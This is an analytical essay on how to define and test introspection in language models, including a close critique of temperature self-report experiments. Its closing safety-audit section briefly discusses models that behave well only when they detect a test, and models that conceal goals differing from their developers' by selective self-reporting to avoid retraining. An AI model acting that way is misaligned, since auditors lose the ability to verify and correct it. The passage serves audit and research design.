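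In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a model's access to a fact about itself that nobody could work out, by deduction or induction, from its training data alone. In their testable version, model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and gets the same question, does not. The fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 fails this test because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails too, since the developer is likely to have put it in the training data or the prompt.

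Taken literally, the first definition may be impossible to satisfy. Training produces the model from its data, so someone with the data and enough computing power could train the model again and observe whatever they wanted to know about it. Training also involves chance, including the random numbers used as starting weights, so the data alone do not determine the result. But this doesn't help much, because if somebody published those numbers along with the data, the model would lose its capacity for introspection under this definition without having changed.

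The test with M2 works better because it replaces "cannot be derived" with "this other model did not derive it". M2 may be stronger than M1, but it has nowhere near the resources to rebuild M1 from scratch. The test therefore implicitly limits the third party's computing resources, and Song and colleagues make that limit explicit. Binder and colleagues relax the test further in their experiments. They show M2 many examples of M1's behaviour instead of all of M1's training data, and assume that the two are roughly equivalent for this purpose.

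Lindsey considers Binder and colleagues' definition "too weak" because it does not exclude inferences from the model's own output. In the elephant example, a model that writes a wild sentence and concludes that its temperature is high has learned something that its training data did not contain. M2, given the same question, would write its own sentence at its own temperature, without access to M1's. M1's guess could therefore meet the definition, even though anybody who read its sentence could have made the same guess. Binder and colleagues avoid this in practice by not letting the model write out any reasoning before it answers. The abstract of an earlier version of their paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), also included the condition that the knowledge "originates from internal states", but the published definition does not specify how the model gets the information.

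Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, a blog post from MIT, asks for "privileged, causal self-consistency", with the practical aim of training models that can explain themselves to users. Suppose a medical model changes its diagnosis to match whatever the user suggests. If it were self-consistent, it would report that the user's suggestion is influencing it. For the consistency to be causal, training the model to stop deferring to users should change its self-report. Li also wants the reverse, so that training the model to report that it ignores user suggestions would make it ignore them.

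This second direction goes beyond self-knowledge, which requires a model's self-description to respond to its internal state but doesn't require that changing the description change the state. It makes sense as a goal for developers who want to control a model through its self-descriptions, and Li accepts that it may be impossible to enforce for every kind of intervention. Someone designing an introspection test can leave it out.

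On Li's account, which is more useful here, a model M1 has privileged access if it explains itself better than another model M2 does, when both have equivalent resources for training and for answering, and M2 can see M1's inputs and outputs. Li doesn't give M1 credit for simulating itself and describing the result, because M2 could run the same simulations of M1. That conflicts with Binder and colleagues, who suggest self-simulation as a natural mechanism for introspection. For example, a model asked whether its answer to some question would be an even number might silently work out the answer and check. An outsider who can run the model can ask it the original question and look at the number, which takes little effort and is almost always right. Self-prediction can therefore pass Li's test if the observer has only records of the model's past behaviour, but fail if the observer has a working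 copy.

### Nobody can test every rival

The definition compares the model with the best outside process that uses no more resources, and no experiment can try every such process. Each observer tested gives only a lower limit on what outsiders could achieve. One observer that matches the model with no more resources is enough to show that the model fails, but however many observers do poorly, an untested one might still do better. Binder and colleagues concede this about their own test in a footnote, where they call M2's failure informative but not proof that nobody could derive the fact from the data.

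A survey is unnecessary when the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to inject a concept, and everything the model reads and writes before its report is the same in both cases. The text then contains no information about the coin, so observers who read only that text cannot do better than chance, whatever method they use and however much computation it takes. A model that reliably does better than chance therefore outperforms all such observers. This is a strong reason to prefer tests in which the experimenter sets the state at random and keeps it out of the text. The guarantee does not extend to observers who can inspect the activations.

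Where the text does contain clues, the researcher has to rely on a reasonable selection of observers, including at least one expected to do well, such as a fresh copy of the model or a model trained on past cases. Otherwise the model may outperform the observers only because they were weak.

### What the cost includes

The table above leaves out training, and including it can reverse the result. If training the small observer model on 10,000 past answers takes 60 units per example, about three times as much as reading one, training takes 600,000 units in all. Spread over the test's 1,000 questions, that is 600 units per question, which puts the observer far over its budget of 100, so the self-report passes. If someone goes on to use the observer for 100,000 questions, training adds only 6 units per question, for a total of 26. The self-report then fails, even though the model and the observer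 haven't changed.

It would also be unfair to count training only for the outsider, because the model learned to describe itself in training too, using an enormous amount of computation. If that computation counted as part of the self-report, the outsider would be allowed enough to train almost any observer. If no training counts, an outsider can prepare for years and then answer with little computation.

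Li's wording suggests giving both sides the same additional training, which is a sensible compromise. The model and the outsider might both learn from the same 10,000 examples of the model's confidence. Li reports early results in which models had an advantage on three kinds of explanation of their own computation, most clearly when there was little training data. Li's explanation is that an outside model first has to learn how the target represents things, whereas the target can reuse machinery it already has. If that is right, outsiders may catch up as the data grow, so it would be better to compare the two at several amounts of training data, not just one, and report where the advantage disappears, if it does. No comparison can fully correct for the differences in the two models' original training.

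A similar question is whether to count computation the model has already done. By the time a model reports its confidence, it has read the quiz question and written an answer, and its activations from those steps are still available. Saying "confident" might take only 2 more units of computation. If only those units count, every observer in the table who reads text uses too much computation, and the probe is the only remaining rival. Counting the whole process, as the table did, is fairer to the outsider and makes the test more demanding. But "computational cost" could mean either, so a paper should state which it uses.

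### Cheap access to a single neuron

A neuron here is a unit in the network whose activity is one of the numbers that make up the activations. A model could have a small circuit that makes it answer "yes" when a particular neuron is active and "no" otherwise. This takes almost no computation, and the answer is almost never wrong. An observer who sees only the conversation would have to guess, so the model easily satisfies the inequality. But it is odd to say that a model introspects just because one part of it is connected to another.

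The problem extends to all of a model's ordinary computation. Each layer of the network takes in the activations of the layer below, which is an extremely reliable way to get information about an internal state and takes little computation. If "any process which yields information" includes this, a language model introspects every time it produces a word.

If the third party sees only text, the definition is too easy to satisfy in this case. Letting the third party look at the neuron would remove the model's advantage, since both could then read it equally easily. But that would also allow probes in general, which would make the definition too hard to satisfy in many other cases, because a model would have to describe its activations better than a measuring instrument can. A further requirement on the report itself could help, such as Lindsey's requirement that the model internally represent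 the state *as* its own, but the definition would then require more than privileged access.

Whether a model counts as introspecting can also change because of events outside the model. Suppose a model's reports of its own uncertainty beat every available observer this year, and next year a laboratory publishes a better observer that uses fewer resources. By the definition, the model no longer introspects, although nothing inside it has changed. This is a serious objection for someone who wants to know what kind of mind or mechanism a system has, because introspection ought to depend on the system. It is less of a problem for someone deciding whether to rely on the model's self-reports, who needs to know whether a source that uses fewer resources has become available.

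## The temperature experiment judged by both definitions

Song and colleagues argued for their thicker definition with an experiment on the same task Comșa and Shanahan had used to illustrate the lightweight one. Comșa and Shanahan had reported a few of Gemini's guesses about its own temperature. Song and colleagues ran the task more than 2,000 times and also showed the generated sentences to other models, so readers can judge the results by both definitions.

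### Study 1: temperature against style

In June 2025, Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the Gemini versions behind the original transcripts were no longer available. They suspected that models take a sentence's creativity as a sign of high temperature. To separate creativity from temperature, they varied the request as well as the temperature. The model had to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence, and the subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the video game *World of Warcraft*).

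The experiment used 21 temperatures, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature. This produced 567 sentences per model, or 2,268 across all models. Because each prompt appears equally often at every temperature, a model that judges the temperature only by the requested style will do no better than chance.

All four models nearly always guessed HIGH when they had been asked to write a crazy sentence and LOW when they had been asked for a factual one, across the whole range of temperatures. The subject of the sentence mattered less, although three of the four guessed HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

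Suppose a model at a temperature of 0.2 is asked for a crazy sentence and writes about an elephant on roller skates arguing with the moon. The sentence is strange because of the request, so its strangeness is no evidence about the temperature. The models had the information they needed to correct for this, since the request was still in the context window, but they mostly failed to do so.

### Study 2: the writer against other readers

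For the second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or lower, or 1.5 or higher. This removed the middle of the range, where neither HIGH nor LOW is clearly right. It left 12 temperatures and 324 sentences per model, half from each end, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then compared three ways of judging each sentence.

| | Self-reflection | Same-model prediction | Other-model prediction |
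|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The model that wrote the sentence, in the same response | The same model, in a new conversation | One of the other three models |
| What it reads | The request, its sentence and its own reflection | The sentence, then a description of the request | The sentence, then a description of the request |
| Temperature of the verdict | The temperature under test | 0 | 0 |

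Self-reflection and same-model prediction use the same weights, so the model's general knowledge and skill are the same in both. Any difference between them should come from having written the sentence in that context. Comparing same-model with other-model prediction keeps the prompt constant and isolates the effect of having the same model write and judge the sentence. A model might find its own prose easier to judge than another model's. The thicker definition depends most directly on comparing self-reflection with other-model prediction, where self-reflection could have both advantages.

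Neither self-reflection nor same-model prediction had an advantage over prediction by other models. Self-reflection and prediction were both no more accurate than chance.

Later accounts of the study tend to omit the last point. Aoki and colleagues write that an outside model "can infer the temperature" from the prompt and the text, which suggests that the outsiders succeeded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of research on how models work internally. It cites the study as a negative result for privileged access and mentions only that models did no better on themselves than on others.

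### Applying the lightweight definition

One requirement of the lightweight definition is accuracy, and the models were not accurate over the whole dataset, so they did not meet that definition. Song and colleagues nevertheless present them as appearing to introspect in the lightweight sense while failing the thicker test.

They show little sign of the required causation either. Let *h* be the share of HIGH verdicts at high temperatures and *l* the share at low temperatures. With equal numbers of each,

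accuracy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *l*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *l*)

Accuracy of 50% therefore means that *h* equals *l*, so raising the temperature did not change how often the model said HIGH overall. With 324 verdicts, chance can easily move accuracy by 5 percentage points either way, so a true difference of about 10 points between *h* and *l* could go unnoticed. Effects in opposite directions on different prompts could also cancel out.

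After a request for a factual sentence, a model that almost always reports LOW is right whenever the temperature is low. Those reports are accurate, but the temperature did not cause them, so they don't meet the lightweight definition. They don't meet the thicker one either, because anyone who knows the request could give the same answer without reading the sentence. The same applies to requests for a crazy sentence, with HIGH in place of LOW.

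The neutral requests are different because the temperature can determine the style. The neutral elephant prompt is nearly identical to Comșa and Shanahan's, but it supplies only 36 of each model's 324 sentences in Study 2. Even with the neutral unicorn and murloc prompts included, two-thirds of the data come from requests that fix the model's verdict in advance, which holds accuracy on those requests at about 50%. A model that was right on 65% of neutral sentences would therefore score only 55% overall, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Some of the reports on neutral sentences may well satisfy the lightweight definition, but testing this would require comparing how often the models answer HIGH at the two ends of the temperature range for neutral requests alone.

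Song and colleagues draw different conclusions about causation from their two studies. After Study 1, they allow that the procedure may show some causal sensitivity to temperature, enough for the lightweight definition but not robust enough for stricter ones. After Study 2, they say the results undermine claims of a causal process from internal state to report. Both conclusions could be true, but of different prompts. If temperature affects the verdict only when nobody has specified a style, the ability that meets the lightweight definition is narrow, and a single adjective in the prompt can remove it.

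### A tie at chance and a tie at high accuracy

A tie between the model and an outside observer fails the thicker definition at any level of accuracy. A tie at chance is weaker evidence, though, because it shows only that neither extracted the information. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, the observers' near-perfect score on intelligence showed that an outsider could reach the right answer without access to the subject's mind. Study 2 did not show that an outsider could do the same for temperature.

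The following accuracies are invented, and they assume that any accurate reports depend on temperature through the sentence.

| Self-reflection | Other models | Lightweight definition | Thicker definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Fails | Fails, but neither side could do the task |
| 85% | 85% | Passes | Fails, because outsiders can do as well |
| 85% | 60% | Passes | Passes against these outsiders |
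| 60% | 85% | Passes, though often wrong | Fails |

The definitions disagree in the second and fourth rows. Song and colleagues' argument needs a result that clearly passes one definition and fails the other, but their pooled result belongs in the first row, where the definitions agree.

The tie in accuracy is more informative alongside Study 1, where all four models made the same mistake on the crazy sentences. This suggests that they relied on the same visible clue. Song and colleagues could strengthen this argument by counting how often the writer and an outside reader gave the same wrong verdict on the same sentence.

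Models can beat chance at judging temperature when they judge a story rather than a sentence and no adjective in the prompt pushes the style one way or the other. In an informal experiment, Lovre had GPT-4 write 200 stories at random temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 and then estimate the temperature of each. The estimates correlated 0.62 with the true values. When two stories' temperatures differed by more than 0.3, GPT-4 gave the higher estimate to the higher-temperature story 83% of the time. This looks like a pass by the lightweight definition, provided that GPT-4 was judging by the story. But an outside reader may well have done equally well, and Lovre never ran the planned comparison with human judges, so the experiment leaves the thicker definition untested.

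### An uneven comparison

The predictors in Study 2 answered at temperature 0, while self-reflection ran at the temperature the experimenters had set for the sentence. Suppose a model correctly judges that a sentence was generated at high temperature, giving HIGH a score of 2 and LOW a score of 0. By the softmax formula, it answers HIGH every time at temperature 0 but only 73% of the time at temperature 2. The same judgment therefore produces fewer correct answers in self-reflection, which could make self-reports less accurate than a predictor that has no better information.

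There is also an effect in the other direction. A model that reflects at high temperature writes an odd reflection, which is a further clue to the setting that the predictors never saw. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The random draw pulls accuracy only part of the way towards 50%, so it could hide a small advantage but probably not a large one.

Song and colleagues also excluded responses that did not end in HIGH or LOW. Lovre found that GPT-4 very often became incoherent at temperatures above 1.5, the upper range in Study 2. The newer models may cope better, but if most of the excluded responses came from that range, the remaining high-temperature sentences were unusually orderly and harder than average to recognise as high-temperature. Lovre also found that stories written at temperatures below 0.5 were all very similar. Three runs of one prompt at a temperature near 0 may give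 almost the same sentence, so the 324 sentences probably contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### What access to temperature could consist of

Song and colleagues do not propose a mechanism that would give a model privileged access to its temperature. The mechanism described here is hypothetical, and neither of their studies found a model using it.

The network never receives the temperature, but it receives each drawn word as input on the next pass. A model could therefore compare these words with the scores it had given them. If many of the drawn words had low scores, the temperature is probably high.

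In the earlier example, "grey", "large" and "purple" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. The average score of the drawn word is 1.85 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.41 at 1.5. Given these exact scores and the best possible rule, a model could correctly identify which of the two temperatures was used 65% of the time from one draw and 89% of the time from ten.

This method would also correct for the requested style. A request for a crazy sentence raises the scores of strange words before the model draws one, so "purple" might have the top score, and drawing it would no longer suggest a high temperature. Judging the temperature by the sentence's style gives the wrong answer in this case. The adjective in the prompt should not mislead a model with access to its own scores, so Study 1 is a good test for such access.

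An outside program can already carry out the comparison. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimates the temperature of a text as the value *T̂* at which

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *z*<sub>drawn,*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> E[*z*<sub>*k*</sub> | *T̂*]

The left side adds up the scores of the tokens the software drew, and the right side adds up the average scores expected at temperature *T̂*. For most of the small and medium-sized models in the study, the estimates were close to the true temperature on texts of 200 tokens. They were unreliable at low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text. They also drifted from the true value at high temperatures, for reasons Mikhaylovskiy could not explain.

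A single sentence offers much less evidence than 200 tokens, especially from a chat model. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that Llama 3.1 70B is nearly certain of most tokens in its own chat responses. If the top token has a probability of 99.7% and there is only one alternative, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the chance of drawing the alternative to only about 5%. Many words in a sentence therefore carry almost no information about the temperature.

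Models seem to have some of the parts this mechanism would need. G. and Lindsey found activations in Llama that track how surprising the latest token was, given the model's own earlier predictions. At a temperature of 1, the drawn tokens' average surprise should equal the model's average uncertainty before each draw. Surprise should be lower than uncertainty at lower temperatures and higher than uncertainty at higher ones. They also found that the model's uncertainty about the next token falls over the course of a low-temperature text and rises over a high-temperature one. The temperature setting can therefore leave a trace in the activations through the drawn tokens.

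It is much less clear whether a model can use that trace in a self-report. G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Llama could often tell, but its verdict did not depend on the activations that track surprise. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in models' answers with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", while the models were still writing. All 19 models became less certain of the tokens that followed, yet fewer than 0.1% of the judged replies stated that a word had been substituted. Some models explained the odd word as a typo or a joke of their own. Cetoli did not ask the models about the words, and they might have reported more if prompted. Still, the result shows that a measurable internal reaction need not appear in what a model writes.

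If a model could use its own scores, the ability would most likely show in self-reflection, because there the model can draw on activations from writing the sentence in answer to the actual request. Same-model prediction uses the same weights but changes the context. Song and colleagues' prediction prompt gives the sentence before it describes the request, and the network processes text from left to right. The predictor therefore processes a crazy sentence before it reaches the request for one, so it will assign low probability to many of its words even if the sentence was generated at a low temperature.

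Another model has different scores as well as a different context. How much this matters depends on the pair of models. Mikhaylovskiy found that Qwen3-8B could estimate the temperature of texts by Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, about as well as a model estimates the temperature of its own texts. A small Gemma model's estimates for texts by Qwen3-14B showed little or no correlation with the actual temperatures.

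If access depends on the original context, self-reflection should beat both same-model prediction and prediction by unrelated models. If access survives a change of context, self-reflection and same-model prediction should both beat prediction by unrelated models. Study 2's results fit neither pattern, so they give no sign of access, although the different verdict temperatures could have masked a weak one.

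Even if the model clearly succeeded at reporting its own temperature, it could not do better than a fresh copy of itself, because a copy given the same request and sentence in the same format can recompute every score.

### Making the test decisive

The model that wrote the texts should be able to do the task. Longer texts would help, and so would Lovre's suggestion of showing the model two texts and asking which came from the higher temperature. The experimenter can use Mikhaylovskiy's estimator, with the model's own scores, to check that the texts contain enough information. If the estimator succeeds and self-reflection remains at chance, the texts contained enough information and the model did not report it. If the estimator also fails, the texts are too short or the temperatures are too close together.

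All judges, including the writer, should give their verdicts at the same temperature, preferably 0. They should also get the request and the text in the same order, and either all of them or none should see any reflection. Incomplete answers should count as errors, or at least be reported separately for each temperature.

Some models are better judges, and some write texts that are easier to judge. To allow for this, each model should judge texts by every model, including itself. Models show evidence of privileged access if they judge their own texts better than expected from how well they judge other models' texts and how well other models judge theirs. The results should also be reported separately for factual, neutral and crazy requests. Detecting a gap between 80% and 85% takes about 900 distinct texts in each condition, several times as many as Study 2 had.

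Holding the visible text fixed, as Aoki and colleagues did in their neurofeedback experiment, would not work here, because identical words give no evidence of the temperature. The closest substitute is to match the texts by style. The experimenter could collect pairs of high- and low-temperature texts that several outside models cannot tell apart but that Mikhaylovskiy's estimator can, using the writer's scores. The writer would then judge these pairs alongside a new set of outside models, since the pairs were chosen because the original ones could not tell them apart. If the writer clearly beat the new models, style could hardly explain it, and the advantage would most likely come from the writer's own probabilities. A fresh copy of the writer should judge the same pairs, to show whether the advantage comes from having written the text or only from having the same weights.

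## What else might be required, and which standard suits which use

A model that judged its own temperature better than every outside model would meet the thicker definition, at least relative to those models. Singh and colleagues argue that such privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense. They add a second-order condition, that the report must come from an internal representation that is about another of the model's representations. An example would be "I produced that answer by guessing", which is about the model's answer rather than the world.

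### Using a state and representing it

When a language model labels a film review "negative", a pattern in its activations produces the label, but nobody would call this introspection, because the model has only classified the review. Singh and colleagues argue that a correct answer about the activations themselves need not be any different. One part of the network responds to another, as happens in every forward pass, and the output happens to be a sentence about the model.

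They explain what is missing by comparing it to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program might store a price of 20 and multiply it by 3. A reflective program can also get a description of its own contents, such as that it has a variable named "price" which holds a whole number, currently 20, and act on that description, for example by stopping if the variable holds text instead of a number. Language models always use their activations, as the ordinary program uses the price, but the second-order condition requires something more like the reflective program's description.

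Their other illustration is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of the activations exceeds a threshold. The norm measures the size of a list of activations and is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if a model's activations normally have a norm of about 100, the threshold might be 110 (these numbers are invented). If an experimenter then adds a steering vector with a norm of 75 at right angles to the activations, the norm rises to √(100² + 75²) = 125, and the rule prints its message.

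The warning is accurate, the tampering caused it, and nobody could have worked it out from the transcript. It therefore meets the lightweight definition, and also the thicker one if the third party sees only text. But the rule only compares a number with a threshold, and doesn't represent activations as activations.

Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would suggest, though not conclusively, that a model has more than such a rule. The signal should track the thing it supposedly represents rather than a cue that usually accompanies it. The threshold rule does poorly on this criterion. A vector of the same size pointing directly against the activations would shrink the norm to 25, and the rule would print nothing although the tampering was just as large. A strange prompt that raised the norm to 115 would trigger the rule without any tampering. The signal should also have the right breadth,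 so a representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Finally, other parts of the model should use the signal as information about the model's own processing, for instance by hedging an answer.

The requirement about use comes from a more general point by the philosopher William Ramsey. A strip made of two metals bends as it warms, but saying that the bend represents the temperature explains nothing extra unless some system uses the strip as a stand-in for it. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for the second-order condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Candidates include the information a state carries, its function, its structure and how the system uses it. A test designer can collect evidence for the condition, but there is no agreed threshold for meeting it.

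### A model pushed to say "love"

Lindsey has a similar requirement. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love", and the model replies "I am thinking about love". The report is accurate, and the state it describes caused the report by an internal route. But "I am thinking about" is a natural way to start the answer, and the stimulation then supplies the word "love". The model may not have recognised anything about its own state until it finished the sentence.

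Lindsey therefore requires a metacognitive representation. Before or while producing the report, the model must register something like "a thought about love", and the report must come from that representation rather than from the bare impulse to say the word. The representation does not have to lead to speech. Lindsey notes that people who cannot speak or write can presumably still introspect, and that better tools might reveal metacognitive representations that a model never puts into words.

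Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not demonstrate such representations directly. The experimenter asks whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts, and an impulse towards "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". Some further step has to lead from the impulse to a judgment about it, and Lindsey argues that the model must have internally represented its recognition of the impulse to take that step.

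The threshold rule shows why this may not follow. If someone connected its signal to the word "yes", the rule would also answer Lindsey's question correctly, as long as it gave no false alarms in ordinary conversations. The disagreement is about whether an internal signal that reliably leads to "yes" already represents the model's state or only reacts to it. Lindsey's question is still much better than asking a model what it is thinking about, because it rules out the most direct way for a state to produce a word.

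### Whose state is it?

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models lack a subject who could introspect. Introspection takes time, so whoever is in the mental state must still exist when the judgment about it is made. Zakharova argues that each step of a chatbot conversation is a separate processing event, linked to the others only by a record of the text. Even Derek Parfit, who thought the self was much less substantial than people suppose, held that a person persists through chains of memories, beliefs and desires with the right kind of cause. Zakharova doubts that rereading a transcript could be such a cause, and compares a model's self-reports to the diary of a fictional character, who does not exist and so has not introspected, however rich the diary is.

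This objection is more convincing for long conversations than for single responses, because within a response, later steps draw on earlier activations as well as on the text. Zakharova also anticipates the reply that a subject could exist for just one forward pass and introspect during it. More trials would not settle the dispute, because it is about what a subject is.

Zakharova's next objection does not depend on persistence. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but it would make no sense for them to think "someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, and they disagree about where it comes from and whether introspection always has it. A model that infers its temperature from a sentence it wrote clearly lacks this immunity, because if an experimenter swapped in another model's sentence, it would report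 that model's temperature as its own.

For a test designer, this comes close to Lindsey's internality requirement, which says that the path from state to report must not run through text the model has already written. A report that relied only on activations would mostly avoid the problem, because those activations normally come from the model's own current run. But an experimenter could still copy in activations from another conversation, and the report would then rely on states that arose elsewhere.

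The remaining objection is that the liberal definition covers ordinary self-regulation. Besides the smart heating system described earlier, Zakharova mentions sweating and the immune system, in which the body monitors and adjusts itself without anyone introspecting. The second-order condition would exclude many of these cases, since a system can respond to its own state without representing it as its own. But Zakharova would presumably also require a subject who does the introspecting.

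### Choices instead of words

All the requirements so far concern how a model produces a verbal report. Ackerman proposes testing models through their choices instead, as researchers do with animals. In one kind of game, a model can either answer a question or pass. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a pass scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it should pass whenever *p* is below one half. The experimenter estimates *p* separately, either from whether the model answers the same question correctly in a baseline test or from how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible answers.

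The model gives its choice as an arbitrary symbol whose meaning the experimenter has just defined. Ackerman chose this format because training text is full of sentences such as "I'm not sure about that", which a model can reproduce without using any self-knowledge, but probably has no examples of this symbol used for passing. Ackerman also thinks that the ability to use self-knowledge matters more for safety than the ability to talk about it, because a system that can act on facts about itself can plan around its own weaknesses or deceive people.

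The game removes one source of false positives but leaves others. Some questions look hard to everybody, so a model could do well by passing on certain topics, such as obscure medieval treaties. The experimenter would still need to check whether an outside model, shown the same questions, could predict which ones the player gets wrong. Even if it could not, a simple circuit could trigger a pass whenever the probabilities are spread out, much as the threshold rule triggers a warning. Animal research ran into the same problem. Singh and colleagues recount that critics explained apparent uncertainty monitoring without second-order processes, and that progress eventually required neural as well as behavioural evidence.

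### Would people pass?

Some of these requirements may be too strict even for humans. Comșa and Shanahan follow inferential accounts, on which people might learn about themselves by rationalising what they just did or simulating what they would do. If so, requiring a dedicated inner monitor would rule out people as well as models.

But this reply does not work against every requirement. Someone who infers from their own shouting that they are angry still has a belief with second-order content, since it is about their anger, even though a bystander could have reached the same conclusion. A model that reads its own wild sentence and concludes that its temperature is high is in a similar position. The threshold rule is in the opposite position.

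| Case | Accurate, and caused by the state | Better than an observer who reads only the text | Represents the state as the system's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model infers a high temperature from its own sentence | Yes | No | Arguably |
| Threshold rule prints a warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model pushed to say "love" reports thinking about love | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

A system can therefore have either privileged access or second-order content without the other, so a test designer who needs both has to test for each.

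Byrne's transparency account makes it harder to say what counts as avoiding introspection. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* considers asking a model whether it would say "yes" if someone asked it whether Lincoln was the 14th president of the United States. The model only has to consider whether Lincoln was the 14th president, which the essay treats as a way to succeed without much introspection. But Byrne holds that people find out what they believe in this same way. *Me, Myself, and π* likewise counts a model's silent reasoning about its own policy (its tendencies to respond one way or another) as introspection. Singh and colleagues object to similar claims because a model can simulate itself in this way without representing its own processing.

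The philosophers Cappelen and Dever are much more optimistic about models. In *Introspective Machines* (2024), they argue that language models may introspect, and may do so better than people. They respond to five objections, one of which is that training data offer no direct route to self-knowledge.

Behaviour may also never separate first-order from second-order processes. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of a creature trained to call out when it sees red. When it calls out at an apple, it might be responding to the apple or to a representation of its own experience of red. Better experiments could help, but the essay suggests that part of the problem may be conceptual, because a single representation might be both first-order and second-order. Singh and colleagues are more hopeful about language models than about people or animals, since researchers can observe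 all of a model's internal computations. But researchers would still have to interpret those computations using one of the disputed theories of representation.

### Where an accurate report is enough

Different uses of self-reports require different things of them, so a test designer can choose a standard before philosophers agree on what introspection is. For example, if a user asks a chatbot whether it searched the web before answering, the model can correctly answer yes by using the record of the search in its context window. That is enough for a user who wants a correct answer, even though anyone with the same record could have given it and the model didn't need to represent its own representations.

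Song and colleagues object that such a report is "no different in practice from using an external evaluator". That is true, but the user may not have an external evaluator, and the model is already in the conversation. Similarly, a patient can use a thermometer to decide whether to stay home from work without having special access to their own temperature. Applying the thicker definition here would mean rejecting a useful report.

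The causal half of the lightweight definition still matters, because a model that usually searches would score well on accuracy by always saying it searched, even though it would be wrong whenever it hadn't. The tester should include many conversations without a search and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Explanations for users

When a model gives reasons for its answer, the most important condition is causation. In Li's medical example, suppose a patient has heartburn after meals, the user suggests acid reflux, and the model diagnoses reflux and says it relied on the heartburn. If the symptoms and the suggestion support the same diagnosis in every test case, that explanation will look right whichever of them produced the diagnosis. The tester has to separate the two, for example by keeping the symptoms the same and changing the suggestion. If the diagnosis changes with the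 suggestion, an explanation that mentions only heartburn is wrong, even though heartburn is a sensible reason to diagnose reflux.

Test cases can also be too easy. Li points out that in a sentence beginning "Paris is the capital of", anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" influence the next word more than "the" does. A model could explain such cases correctly from general knowledge of language. Comparing the model with an outside observer helps check whether the questions are too easy, even if the test's designer does not require privileged access.

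Li does insist on it, in order to find failures that would take more resources to find from outside. That matters to a developer choosing between training a model to explain itself and training a separate explainer. A user who only wants to know what drove the diagnosis could rely on an equally faithful explanation from another system, although Li warns that conflicting explanations from two systems could undermine trust. Li sees no obvious practical benefit of metacognition for interpretability. This seems right for the diagnosis, because the user needs to know whether the suggestion changed the answer, and it doesn't matter to them how the model represented this.

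### Confidence in answers

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a form of accuracy, but it is too weak a test on its own. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| | Stated confidence | Wrong answers found by checking 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% on every answer | About 12 of 30 |
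| Model B | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 24 of 30 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but Model A's confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check, so a user who checks 40 at random finds about 12 mistakes. A user of Model B can check the 40 doubtful answers and find about 24. For choosing which answers to check, confidence needs to rise and fall with the chance that each answer is right.

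Causation starts to matter when the questions change. Confidence based on whether a name is familiar, the shortcut described earlier, may work well on a test about famous people but fail when the name is familiar but the model lacks the facts, so the tester should include questions about such names.

Song and colleagues list calibration among the purposes for which privileged access matters. It matters to a company deciding whether to pay for an outside estimator of the model's reliability, which the company should use if it costs less and does as well. But a calibrated and discriminating estimate is equally useful to the user whichever system produces it. A second-order representation is not obviously necessary either. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model can assess its own uncertainty without anything as robust as introspection.

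### Safety audits

Safety auditors check whether a model has dangerous abilities or goals, or behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Song and colleagues hope that introspection could let auditors bypass external evaluators. This use requires privileged access, because auditors learn nothing new from a self-report that an outsider could match.

A weaker test can also create false confidence. Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it recognised a scenario as a test. The model rereads the transcript, finds nothing suspicious and answers no. An outside model reads the same transcript and agrees. The auditor may take this agreement as independent confirmation, but both answers rely on the same visible clues, so neither would reveal a case in which something not visible in the transcript had led the model to recognise the test.

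The third party in such a test should represent the method the auditor would use without self-reports. An outside auditor who can only chat with the model should compare its self-reports with the judgments of another model reading the text. A developer can inspect activations, and so should compare the self-reports with the best available probe. Self-reports that are more accurate than the text reader but not the probe would be useful to the outside auditor and much less useful to the developer.

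None of the definitions requires honesty. Lindsey warns that a model with real introspective awareness might better recognise that its goals differ from its developers' intentions, and might learn to hide this by reporting selectively. Interpretability researchers' most important job might then be to build "lie detectors" for self-reports. Privileged access makes the problem worse, because the more a model can learn about itself that nobody else can, the less an auditor can verify. A model that accurately reports harmless planted states may still hide something when honesty would lead to retraining. Auditors should therefore also test whether a model accurately reports planted states that it has a reason to conceal.

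Ackerman's approach is also useful because a model might use information about itself without mentioning it, which a verbal test would miss. An auditor who wants to know whether a model *could* exploit self-knowledge should look at its choices as well as its statements.

### Evidence about moral status

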